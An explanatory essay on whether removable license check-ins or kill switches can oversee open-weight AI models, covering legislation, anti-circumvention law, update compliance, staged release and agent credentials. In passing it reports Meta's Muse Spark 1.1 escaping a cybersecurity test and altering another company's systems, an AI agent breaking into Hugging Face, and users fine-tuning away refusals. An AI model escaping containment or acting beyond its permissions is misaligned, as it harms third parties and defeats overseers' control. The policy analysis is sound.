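According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable after a new finding. An order could work well against an open-weight model if it came before the developer published the weights. The summary doesn't mention copies that people have already downloaded.

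The threshold may also be too high to include the largest open-weight models. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter a model uses and each word fragment it learns from. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so to reach the threshold it would have to train on about

10<sup>26</sup> / (6 × 1.04 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 160 trillion fragments.

Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. This estimate leaves out some later training that the bill would count, but Kimi K3 could easily fall below the threshold.

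### California's earlier answer

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest AI models, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and stopping the model and its derivatives from operating. The duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and most fine-tuned versions, but the developer didn't have to be able to stop copies that other people had downloaded. Lawmakers clarified this limit after open-source developers objected to an earlier version of the bill.

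SB 1047 would have addressed downloaded copies mainly through duties on developers before release. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A publisher of open weights would therefore have had to consider what people might do with copies it could no longer shut down.

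Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls much narrower. The law requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived the kill switch from the vetoed bill. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), Newsom asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one.

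The experts published their recommendations in November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that they want state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

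The effect of such a bill on open-weight models depends on how it defines a shutdown. If it reuses the limit in SB 1047, developers won't have to control downloaded copies. Without that limit, requiring developers to demonstrate a complete shutdown could effectively ban them from publishing the weights of the largest models.

### Open models under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and certain other information.

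The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This is a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and Kimi K3 would reach it after training on about 16 trillion fragments. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Suppliers of such models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, even if anyone can download the weights.

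A smaller model could lose its exemption if it requires a check-in. The exemption requires a license that lets people freely use, change and share the model, and European Commission guidelines from 2025 rule out licenses that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Moonshot AI's clause for large hosts seems to fail this test. A license that let the developer withdraw permission at any time would probably fail too.

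The Act also lets the Commission request that a supplier restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A supplier that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. It doesn't explain how a supplier could do this with weights on other people's computers. A company could take down its download page, but this would only slow the spread of new copies.

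### The US voluntary review

A review before release is a government's last chance to prevent copies of an open-weight model from spreading. The US has a pre-release review program, but it apparently excludes open-weight models. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked AI companies to voluntarily let the government test their models' advanced cyber capabilities. Companies would provide access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

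MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the government's review program except that it seems to exclude open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies campaigned against proposals to restrict Chinese models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a mistake, but says this doesn't justify exempting them from safety reviews.

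MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. A closed version, 1.1, escaped from a cybersecurity test through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd for the government to review only the closed version, since Meta can still switch that one off but couldn't switch off other people's copies of 1.2 once the weights were public.

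A common objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies, correctly, that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them, but the owner of a closed model can end the customer's access afterwards. A better reason to review an open model is to find out what it can do without its safeguards. If those capabilities are dangerous, the developer can still decide not to publish it.

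### Could a law forbid removing a check?

Governments could also make rules for users. Many countries already prohibit circumvention, which means getting past a technical restriction without permission from whoever imposed it. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits people from bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and from distributing tools that help others do so (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). Anyone harmed by a violation can sue, even if they don't own the copyright.

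A permission check on open weights may not legally count as controlling access to them. In 2004, a US appeals court ruled on an electronic check that Lexmark printers used to reject other companies' toner. The court held that the check did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. Similarly, if one runtime requires permission but the same weights open in other runtimes, the check controls access to the runtime and not to the weights. Training an open model to refuse has the same weakness, because anyone can still read and change its weights.

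In 2010, another appeals court drew a similar distinction for the online game *World of Warcraft*. The court found that the publisher's monitoring program controlled access to the live game world, which also needed the publisher's server, but not to the game code on players' own computers, which they could read without the program. In practice, too, protection held better when a server did essential work.

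The DMCA applies more clearly to encrypted weights, because nobody can read them without a key. But it protects only access controls on copyrighted works, and it's unclear whether a model's weights are copyrighted.

### Does copyright protect weights?

US copyright law requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025, when it rejected a copyright claim that named an AI system as the only author of a picture. An algorithm sets a model's billions of weights during training, and no person chooses any of them. But people design the model, select the training data and decide how the training will work, and a court might consider those choices creative enough for copyright. No US court seems to have settled whether weights can be copyrighted.

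The software around the weights is easier to protect, because people write it and copyright clearly covers it. A vendor of closed models could therefore put its check in its own runtime and argue that anyone who altered the runtime had bypassed a lock on that program. This would help less against someone who only wanted the weights.

European law raises similar doubts. The EU's general copyright directive requires member states to prohibit circumvention, but only for works and certain other protected material, such as databases that took substantial investment. It isn't obvious that model weights fall into either category. A separate directive on computer programs is narrower, since it targets people who distribute circumvention tools or possess them for commercial purposes, not private users who alter their own copies.

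A vendor can also forbid removal by contract. This could deter a business customer, which has assets to lose and wants to keep buying from the vendor. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who received a leaked copy may not have. Without copyright in the weights, the vendor would have a weaker claim against that person.

### Licenses that allow the change

Many open-weight developers have given users permission to alter their models. Alibaba published Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 license, which grants an irrevocable right to modify and share the work. DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT license. If either model had contained a check, users could have removed it with the owner's permission, so the DMCA would not have applied. A developer could choose stricter terms for its next model, but people could keep using the old one.

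Anyone who distributes a program under version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a common software license, gives up any legal power to stop users from circumventing technical restrictions as they exercise their rights under the license. A developer who built a check-in into a runtime with this license could not use anti-circumvention law to stop users from removing it.

Other licenses are stricter. In the 2024 terms for its first Gemma models, Google reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believed that someone had broken the rules. Google could legally revoke permission, but the downloaded weights contained nothing it could use to make the model stop.

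### A new law against removal

A legislature could avoid the uncertainty about copyright by directly banning the removal of AI safety checks. The US Clean Air Act offers a precedent, since it prohibits people from disabling the pollution controls on vehicles, including their own. In 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed or disabled the controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, or roughly 15% of the trucks originally sold with them.

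If model users complied at the same rate, 85% would keep the check. That might be enough for usage reports, but not for stopping a few people who could do great harm. Enforcement would also be harder than it is for trucks, which have license plates and, in many states, periodic inspections.

People who publish altered weights might claim that a ban violates their freedom of speech. In 2001, a US appeals court rejected this defense from a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, although it accepted that computer code can be speech. A law against distributing altered models might therefore survive a challenge, but the DVD case doesn't settle how a court would treat changes people make privately on their own machines.

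### Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38

Denuvo's lawsuit against an anonymous cracker shows how hard such rules can be to enforce even when the law is fairly clear. In September 2026, the company sued the cracker, known as voices38, in a federal court in California over 26 games, including *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Black Myth: Wukong*. Denuvo doesn't own the copyrights in the games, so it relied on the DMCA's rules against circumvention. It asked for damages and an order forbidding voices38 from bypassing its protection in any game, including future ones. Van der Sar believes it was Denuvo's first lawsuit against a cracker in a US court.

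Denuvo first had to find out whom it was suing. On October 16, the court allowed it to demand account information from three companies:

| Company | Reply | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Discord, a chat service | October 23 | A deleted account with no email address, phone number or internet address |
| Valve, which runs Steam | October 28 | Records for seven accounts with different email addresses and billing names |
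| Reddit | October 30 | Eleven objections and no data |

The Steam records pointed to several countries, including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that the name on one account changed to "[deleted]" on the day the court approved the demands. Denuvo takes this as a sign that voices38 knows about the case.

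Denuvo has asked for 90 more days, until March 15, according to Sobiraj (2026) in *Denuvo versus voices38*. It wants to follow up on the email and internet addresses and examine cryptocurrency payments. Some of this work would need further court orders or legal help from abroad. Meanwhile, voices38 has continued to release cracks, including one for *Phantom Blade Zero* in November.

The lawsuit may still help Denuvo. Van der Sar notes that the company could win by default if voices38 never appears, then use the judgment to get accounts and download links removed. The threat of legal action also seems to have affected DenuvOwO, which disbanded after Denuvo sued. But three months after the complaint, Denuvo has neither identified the defendant nor stopped the cracks.

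A publisher trying to protect a check-in on open weights would be in a worse position, because it might not have a copyright to rely on and would have more people to find. Very few people can crack Denuvo, but thousands of altered open-weight models are already available. Many of their makers use public accounts on Hugging Face, so a publisher could identify some of them more easily than voices38. But if removing a check became illegal, they could publish anonymously too, and someone who removed a check at home and shared nothing would leave no account for a court to investigate.

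## What does a check-in give and cost the people who comply?

People who leave a removable check-in switched on can get security fixes and warnings about faulty versions, and their reports help the publisher find problems. But they also depend on a server that may fail, shut down, record what they do or be taken over by someone who misuses it. People who remove the check-in avoid these risks, and they probably include most of the people a safety rule is meant to stop.

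### How many users keep a default check?

In 2009, Google's Chrome browser contacted an update server every five hours, even when the browser was closed. If there was a new version, Chrome downloaded and installed it without asking, and the user got it at the next restart. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared this system with those of three other browsers. They used anonymized logs from Google's web servers, which record the version number that a browser sends when it requests a page. SC Media's *Chrome most updated browser* gives the results three weeks after a new release:

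| Browser | How it updated in 2009 | Users on the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Checked every five hours and installed automatically | 97% |
| Firefox | Checked often and asked the user to accept | 85% |
| Safari | Checked on a schedule the user chose, then usually asked | 53% |
| Opera | Checked weekly and sent the user to a download page | 24% |

Opera also checked for updates by default, but updating meant reinstalling it from scratch, with about ten decisions along the way. A check alone therefore achieves little if the user has to do the rest. Firefox let users turn updates off and Chrome at the time did not, so Firefox's 85% is probably a better guide than Chrome's 97% to what a default can achieve when users can turn it off.

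Software for local models could be kept much more up to date. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) spent a year tracking copies of Ollama, a popular runtime, that anyone could reach over the internet. For five known security flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded. The true rate may be higher, because a machine that changed its address before upgrading wouldn't count, and half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. People who leave a runtime open to the internet are also probably less careful than most users.

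A publisher could use a check-in to replace a faulty model in much the same way, but the downloads would be far larger. Replacing a 15-gigabyte model on a million installations would require sending 15 million gigabytes. Google handled heavy demand by announcing a new version in response to only some of the browsers' update checks. A model's publisher could spread out downloads the same way but send the warning about the faulty model to everyone at once.

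Check-ins can also show a publisher which versions people still use and how often those versions fail. But version details could also help attackers choose an attack that would work. Microsoft's Internet Explorer left the detailed version number out of its page requests, reportedly for this reason. As a result, Duebendorfer and Frei couldn't measure how quickly its users updated.

Publishers can lose these benefits by misusing updates. *Quantifying Users' Beliefs about Software Updates* (2018) cites research in which Android users turned off automatic updates after bad experiences with them. Techdirt objects that 2K delivered its 14-day check through an update to games people had already bought. Customers who learn that an update can take something away have a good reason to refuse the next one, including one that fixes a security flaw.

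### Why 99% compliance can miss everyone who matters

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 installations and 99% of them keep the default check-in. Suppose also that 100 users intend serious harm and all of them use an altered copy without the check. These numbers are invented.

| | Installations | Users who intend harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the check-in | 990,000 | 0 |
| Use an altered copy | 10,000 | 100 |

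The server receives reports from 990,000 installations and from none of the 100. If the publisher persuaded another 9,000 users to comply, compliance would rise to 99.9%, but the server would still receive no reports from the 100. If all 100 resumed checking in, compliance would rise only from 99% to 99.01%. The publisher can therefore learn almost nothing about what the 100 are doing from the overall rate.

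A random 99% sample would include about 99 of the 100. But users choose whether to be in this sample, and those who plan to do harm have the strongest reason to stay out. The publisher's records would show no misuse, just as they would if nobody were misusing the model.

Some criminals are careless, so it is unlikely that all 100 would take an altered copy. If half of them kept the check-in, the publisher would have to find 50 people among 990,000, using reports that contain little more than an account, a device and a version number. Even a test that caught all 50 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 9,900 innocent users. The publisher would probably also need to examine people's prompts to run such a test.

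When a model's fault is accidental, as when it gives a doctor wrong doses, the user wants the correction as much as the publisher wants to send it. For this kind of recall, 99% compliance means that the warning can reach 99% of installations.

### When the server fails

Blizzard's *Diablo III*, released in May 2012, required a connection even for people playing alone. More than two million people had ordered it in advance. According to GamesBeat's *Diablo III’s “Error 37” sends the Internet into a meme-making tizzy*, the login servers reached full capacity on the first night and locked players out of the whole game. PCR's *Diablo III launch day server woes* (2012) reports that Blizzard took the American servers down for emergency maintenance that it said would take an hour but took three. Some owners waited more than half a day to play. The problems returned in the Americas and Europe, and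 The Christian Science Monitor's *Diablo 3* (2012) quotes Blizzard admitting that its preparations "did not go far enough."

Longer-lasting tokens protect existing users from a failure like this, but they don't help new customers who are waiting for their first token. A model's publisher could avoid this by letting each new copy run without a token for its first few weeks.

A check can delay software even if the software is designed to work without an answer. When someone opens an app on a Mac, macOS may check with Apple whether the developer's certificate has been revoked. On November 12, 2020, Apple's server became very slow, and apps on many Macs took minutes to open. Macs with no connection skipped the check and were unaffected, while connected Macs kept waiting for a server that was still partly working. A runtime meant to tolerate failures therefore also needs a short timeout.

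### When the publisher closes the server

A failed server usually comes back, but a publisher can also close one for good. After Ubisoft made *The Crew* unplayable in 2024, the YouTuber Ross Scott started Stop Killing Games, a campaign for publishers to leave games playable when they end support. Its official EU petition collected more than 1.29 million valid signatures and reached the required threshold in 24 member states, according to the European Commission (2026).

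On June 16, 2026, the European Commission declined to propose a law. Its *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026) cites intellectual property rights as one reason and points to existing protections for buyers. Sellers must tell buyers in advance how long the contract lasts, and buyers may be entitled to a partial refund if a game closes sooner than they could reasonably expect. The Commission plans to begin talks on a voluntary code of conduct by the end of 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal* (2026), the code would not require publishers to release offline modes or tools for running private servers.

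The campaign now wants the European Parliament to add such rules to the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection bill. Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026) quotes Scott's claim that a majority of the Parliament supports the campaign. The strongest evidence Scott gives is a formal inquiry that 45 of the 720 members signed. The Commission presented the bill on November 11. Petrov's *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (2026) reports that game preservation is not among the bill's main measures. Parliament and the member states can still change the text.

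A California bill described in *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) would go further, requiring publishers to keep a game usable for three years after the last sale. A publisher that discontinued a game would have to offer a way to keep playing, such as an offline mode, unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. A state Senate committee passed the bill on June 29.

Closure would be easier to handle for a local model than it was for *The Crew*, because a license server does none of the model's computation. Before shutting down, the publisher could issue a final token that never expires. It could also leave that token with an independent organization in advance, in case it went bankrupt first. But nobody could then recall the model. The Express Tribune reports that the Commission's reasons for refusing a law included the security risks of unsupported software, and a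 regulator might likewise want an abandoned model with a known flaw to stop running.

### Private use and disconnected sites

A license check can reveal more than whether someone has paid. In October 2014, Adobe confirmed that its e-book program, Digital Editions, was sending data to the company on how long people read a book and how much of it they had read. Adobe said it collected the data for purposes such as validating licenses. The program sent the data unencrypted, so other people on the same network could read it.

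A check-in could reveal private information about the user even if it never included a prompt. Each request comes from an internet address, which often indicates a city or an employer. A laptop that checks in once a day gives the publisher 365 dated addresses a year, enough to reconstruct many of a journalist's or lawyer's trips.

Some users can't connect at all. In June 2013, Microsoft announced that its Xbox One console would have to go online every 24 hours. American sailors were among those who objected, and a Microsoft executive suggested that people without a connection buy the older Xbox 360. Microsoft dropped the requirement within two weeks.

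Other organizations, such as operators of power stations and military networks, often keep their most sensitive computers offline to make them harder to attack. Staff could carry a token in on a USB drive, but each transfer creates an opportunity for an attacker. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, probably reached an isolated Iranian nuclear site on such a drive. A 14-day token would require 26 transfers a year, while a license file like the ones Microsoft sells to disconnected customers would require only one.

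### One server that can stop everyone

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers broke into the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage its customers' modems, and used it to disable tens of thousands of them across Europe. An intruder who controlled a license server could similarly refuse every renewal, and wouldn't need the publisher's signing key, because refusing a token takes no signature. In the invented example, up to 990,000 installations would stop working, while the 100 people who intended harm would be unaffected.

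The damage could be worse if the same system also delivered updates. In June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread the destructive software NotPetya, which damaged companies around the world. A publisher can reduce this risk by keeping the key that signs updates on a machine with no network connection.

The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off customers everywhere from two hosted models. With a check-in, a similar lawful order could also stop compliant copies of a local model in other countries. An American official might consider this the purpose of the system, but it might lead a hospital in Brazil to choose a different model.

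### Are the costs acceptable for the most capable models?

Supporters of a check-in requirement can argue that it places a limited burden on the people who comply, while the harm it is meant to prevent may have no such limit. The largest open-weight models need servers, which usually have a connection and professional staff, so renewing a token would be a minor task. A requirement that covered only these models would also exempt nearly all home users.

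Suppose that failures, administration and lost privacy cost the operators of one such model a total of $1 million a year, which is also an invented number. To be worth that cost, the check-in would have to lower the yearly probability of an event that caused $100 million in damage by one percentage point. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order at that level of damage. For an event that caused $10 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough.

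This is a good argument for a check-in that works, but a much weaker one for a check-in that users can remove. If everyone who intends harm uses an altered copy, the check-in doesn't make deliberate misuse any less likely, so it has no benefit there, however large the potential disaster. It could still prevent accidents, because operators generally want to know if their version is faulty. But a warning would give them that information without making their software depend on a server's permission.

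### Designs that would cost less

If users can remove a check-in, it mostly affects people who are willing to cooperate, so the publisher gains little by shutting down their software after a missed check. The runtime could instead show a warning and keep working. A publisher that still wanted the software to stop after a missed check could use long-lived tokens and accept slower revocation.

The check-in could also collect much less data. The publisher could post a signed list of faulty versions instead of asking each runtime for its version. Every runtime would download the same list and check whether its own version was on it, so the check-in would not reveal which model anyone was using. The server would still receive users' internet addresses, but the publisher could choose not to store them.

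Publishers can even collect statistics on incidents without knowing who had one. With a method called randomized response, each device tosses a virtual coin. On heads, it truthfully reports whether it had an incident, and on tails, it answers yes or no at random. If a share *y* of all devices answers yes, the true share *p* is approximately

*p* = 2*y* − 0.5.

If 3% of the 990,000 devices had an incident, about 26.5% would answer yes. The publisher's estimate would usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure, but a yes from any one device would prove very little. Google has used a more elaborate version of this method in Chrome.

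As with chip licenses, several organizations could share the power to sign tokens. The number of signatures a token needs then matters a lot. The next table assumes that each organization independently has a 1% chance of losing its key to a thief and a 1% chance of being unable to sign when a renewal is due.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can issue tokens | Chance that nobody can renew |
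|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against forged permissions, but any one organization could then stop every compliant user. Requiring two of the three is safer in both respects than relying on a single organization. The calculation assumes that the three fail independently, which they wouldn't if one government could give orders to all of them or if they all used the same vulnerable software. They would therefore need to be in different countries and run separate systems.

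## Which kinds of oversight work without a connection?

Developers and governments can limit the harm from a disconnected model by controlling which models developers publish, where people can get them and who has the computing power to train the next ones, and by protecting likely targets. None of these measures needs a report from the running model. The decision to publish matters most, because it affects every later copy, but nobody can reverse it. Once the weights are public, banks, websites and other services can still impose one kind of binding check on a local agent by refusing to deal with it.

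| Measure | Who or what has to act | Effect on a copy that never contacts its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | The user's software | None |
| Account ban | A server the user needs | None |
| Remote shutdown | The user's software | None |
| Recall of a faulty version | The user's software | None, unless the user hears about the fault elsewhere |
| Decisions before release | The developer | Determines whether the copy exists and what it can do |
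| Control of distribution | Download sites and hosts | Makes new copies harder to get |
| Control of large-scale computing | Chip sellers and data centers | None, but may delay more capable models |
| Defenses around targets | The people at risk | Reduces the harm the copy can do |
| Agent credentials | Banks, websites and other services | Blocks the copy from services that ask for them |

### Testing the version people could run

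Because users can easily remove a model's refusals, a developer needs to know what the model can do without them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before publishing them. It fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, then measured how much these versions could help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage.

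The altered versions gave no more help than open-weight models people could already download, so Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but it could allow danger to increase gradually. If developers treat a 5% improvement on some hazardous task as immaterial, ten releases, each 5% better than the last, would compound to a 63% improvement (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63). One careless developer could also raise the baseline for everyone else. Thinking Machines calls the comparison important but not sufficient, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

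A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, this filtering resisted fine-tuning much better than trained refusals did. Thinking Machines expects it to suit parts of biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, but warns that a capable model might work out some of the missing facts. Filtering would probably help less with hacking, which relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

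### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines also recommends widening access gradually. A release could go through four stages:

1. A small group of trusted organizations uses the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
2. The public uses the hosted model while the developer watches for misuse.
3. Users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, without receiving the weights.
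4. The developer publishes the weights.

The developer can stop at any stage. Through the third stage, it can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access, but it loses these powers at the fourth. A check-in is supposed to provide the same powers for local models. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the third stage because it offers hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service. The company hasn't yet specified what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next.

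One developer's caution helps only until another releases a similar model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, so that they could prepare their defenses. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (Zhipu) could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Defenders therefore had a head start of about five months, which is enough time to fix many software flaws but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

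Some proposals would add a stage between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users, for approved purposes. Özcan and colleagues likewise want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety and the risks in each case. Sharing weights with a hundred approved laboratories is much safer than posting them publicly, but a single leak would have the same result as publication.

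### What could a ban on distribution reach?

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but argues that safety reviews need to be backed by a ban on dangerous models that fail them. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or use a model hosted by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US law could apply to all of these. MacCarthy compares such a ban to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which governments enforce even though some people break them. A banned model would be much less attractive to ordinary companies and users.

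MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop law-abiding Americans while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy thinks this overstates how easily criminals could get a banned model, but agrees that foreign hosts and users are a real problem. To address it, MacCarthy proposes that the United States cooperate with other countries, particularly China, which already works with it against child abuse networks and online scam centers. MacCarthy would also make access to the US market conditional on passing the reviews, to give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

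MacCarthy is probably right that a ban could greatly reduce ordinary use. It would do less about copies people already have, because they can pass them on without Hugging Face or a cloud company. Someone who received Kimi K3 from a friend would still need a server to run it, and a ban could stop American companies from knowingly renting one out for that purpose. But Qwen3.6 27B fits on a cheap USB drive and runs on a gaming graphics card. A ban on distribution would therefore work best against the largest models, and better still if it took effect before they were published.

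### Export controls on weights

Similarly, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints."

US controls on model weights have so far not applied to published models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department announced a worldwide license requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tech Policy Press adds that open-weight models have not been subject to licensing because nobody can practically contain them after publication, and that the department isn't currently enforcing the requirement even for closed models.

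A ban on downloads might also be illegal. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, points out that all the restrictions Congress has enacted concern the government's own purchases and systems. For example, the defense bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days.

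The Chinese government is better placed to act because it has authority over the companies that make most of the leading open-weight models, and can use it before they release a model. It is reportedly considering export controls on their most advanced weights. But in July, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Even a strict Chinese rule would affect only future releases, since people elsewhere already have the current weights.

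### What would an identity check at a data center show?

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting American chips in other countries. Overseas data centers that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centers need a license for advanced chips they use to provide "significant" computing power to any company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

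A data center would learn from these checks who the customer is, but not which model the customer runs. Suppose a company rents a server and installs Kimi K3. The data center knows the company's name, how many chips it uses and for how long. It may also see how busy the chips are and how much data goes in and out. From this information, it would struggle to distinguish an altered copy of Kimi K3 from the original, or a copy that writes malicious software from one that answers customers' emails. The data center controls the machines, so it could inspect what they run, but many customers wouldn't accept that, and confidential computing is designed to prevent it.

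Identity checks, like chip licenses, are more useful against large training runs than against running a finished model, because a customer who needs thousands of chips for months stands out. Kimi K3 can run on a server with eight chips, and requiring a license from every customer with eight chips would catch a huge number of ordinary businesses. Companies that run the model on their own servers, in their own buildings, wouldn't face an identity check.

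Control of large-scale computing therefore mainly affects future models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot AI's releases could grow from six months to a year or more. If that happens, freely available models will improve more slowly, but every copy of Kimi K3 will work as well as before. Chip licenses could affect only the copies that run on chips with the necessary check.

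### Defending the likely targets

An attacker can run a model offline but has to connect to a bank's network to break into it. The bank can detect and block the attack without knowing which model the attacker used. In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Faster security updates could have helped if the attacker exploited known flaws, but a check-in would have helped only if the attacker had left it switched on.

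Open-weight models can also help defenders. After an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked leading hosted models to analyze the attack, but their safeguards interfered because the models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. The model analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which Hugging Face said would usually take days. The company also didn't have to send sensitive data to anyone else.

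Defenses keep up better in some fields than in others. A software company can send a correction to millions of computers in a day, but even a fast vaccination campaign takes many months. For biological threats, overseeing the supply of materials may work better. Many companies that make DNA to order already check their customers and the sequences they request. This check works the same way whether a customer got advice from a hosted model, a local model or a textbook, but it misses people who use a supplier that doesn't check.

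### When services ask an agent for credentials

Many local models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with other software and online services. An agent that books a flight has to contact an airline, even if it never contacts its developer. The airline can refuse to sell a ticket unless the agent presents a credential. Like a bank that insists on attestation, the airline can enforce this requirement on a local agent because it controls something the user wants.

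*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Other people could use it to look up information about the system, for example whether it has a safety certificate or whom to contact if it malfunctions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, extends existing login standards so that a person can give an agent limited authority to act for them. A payment could work like this:

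1. The bank verifies a customer's identity and signs a credential that allows the customer's agent to spend up to $200 a day until June 30.
2. The agent sends the credential with each payment request and signs the request with a private key on the customer's computer.
3. The bank verifies both signatures, the spending limit and the date, and confirms that it has not revoked the credential.
4. If any check fails, the bank refuses the payment.

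The credential resembles a license server's token, but the bank checks it on its own computers. A customer could retrain the model, replace the runtime and set the clock back without affecting the bank's decision. Revocation also takes effect at the agent's next request, so the bank doesn't have to wait for an old token to expire.

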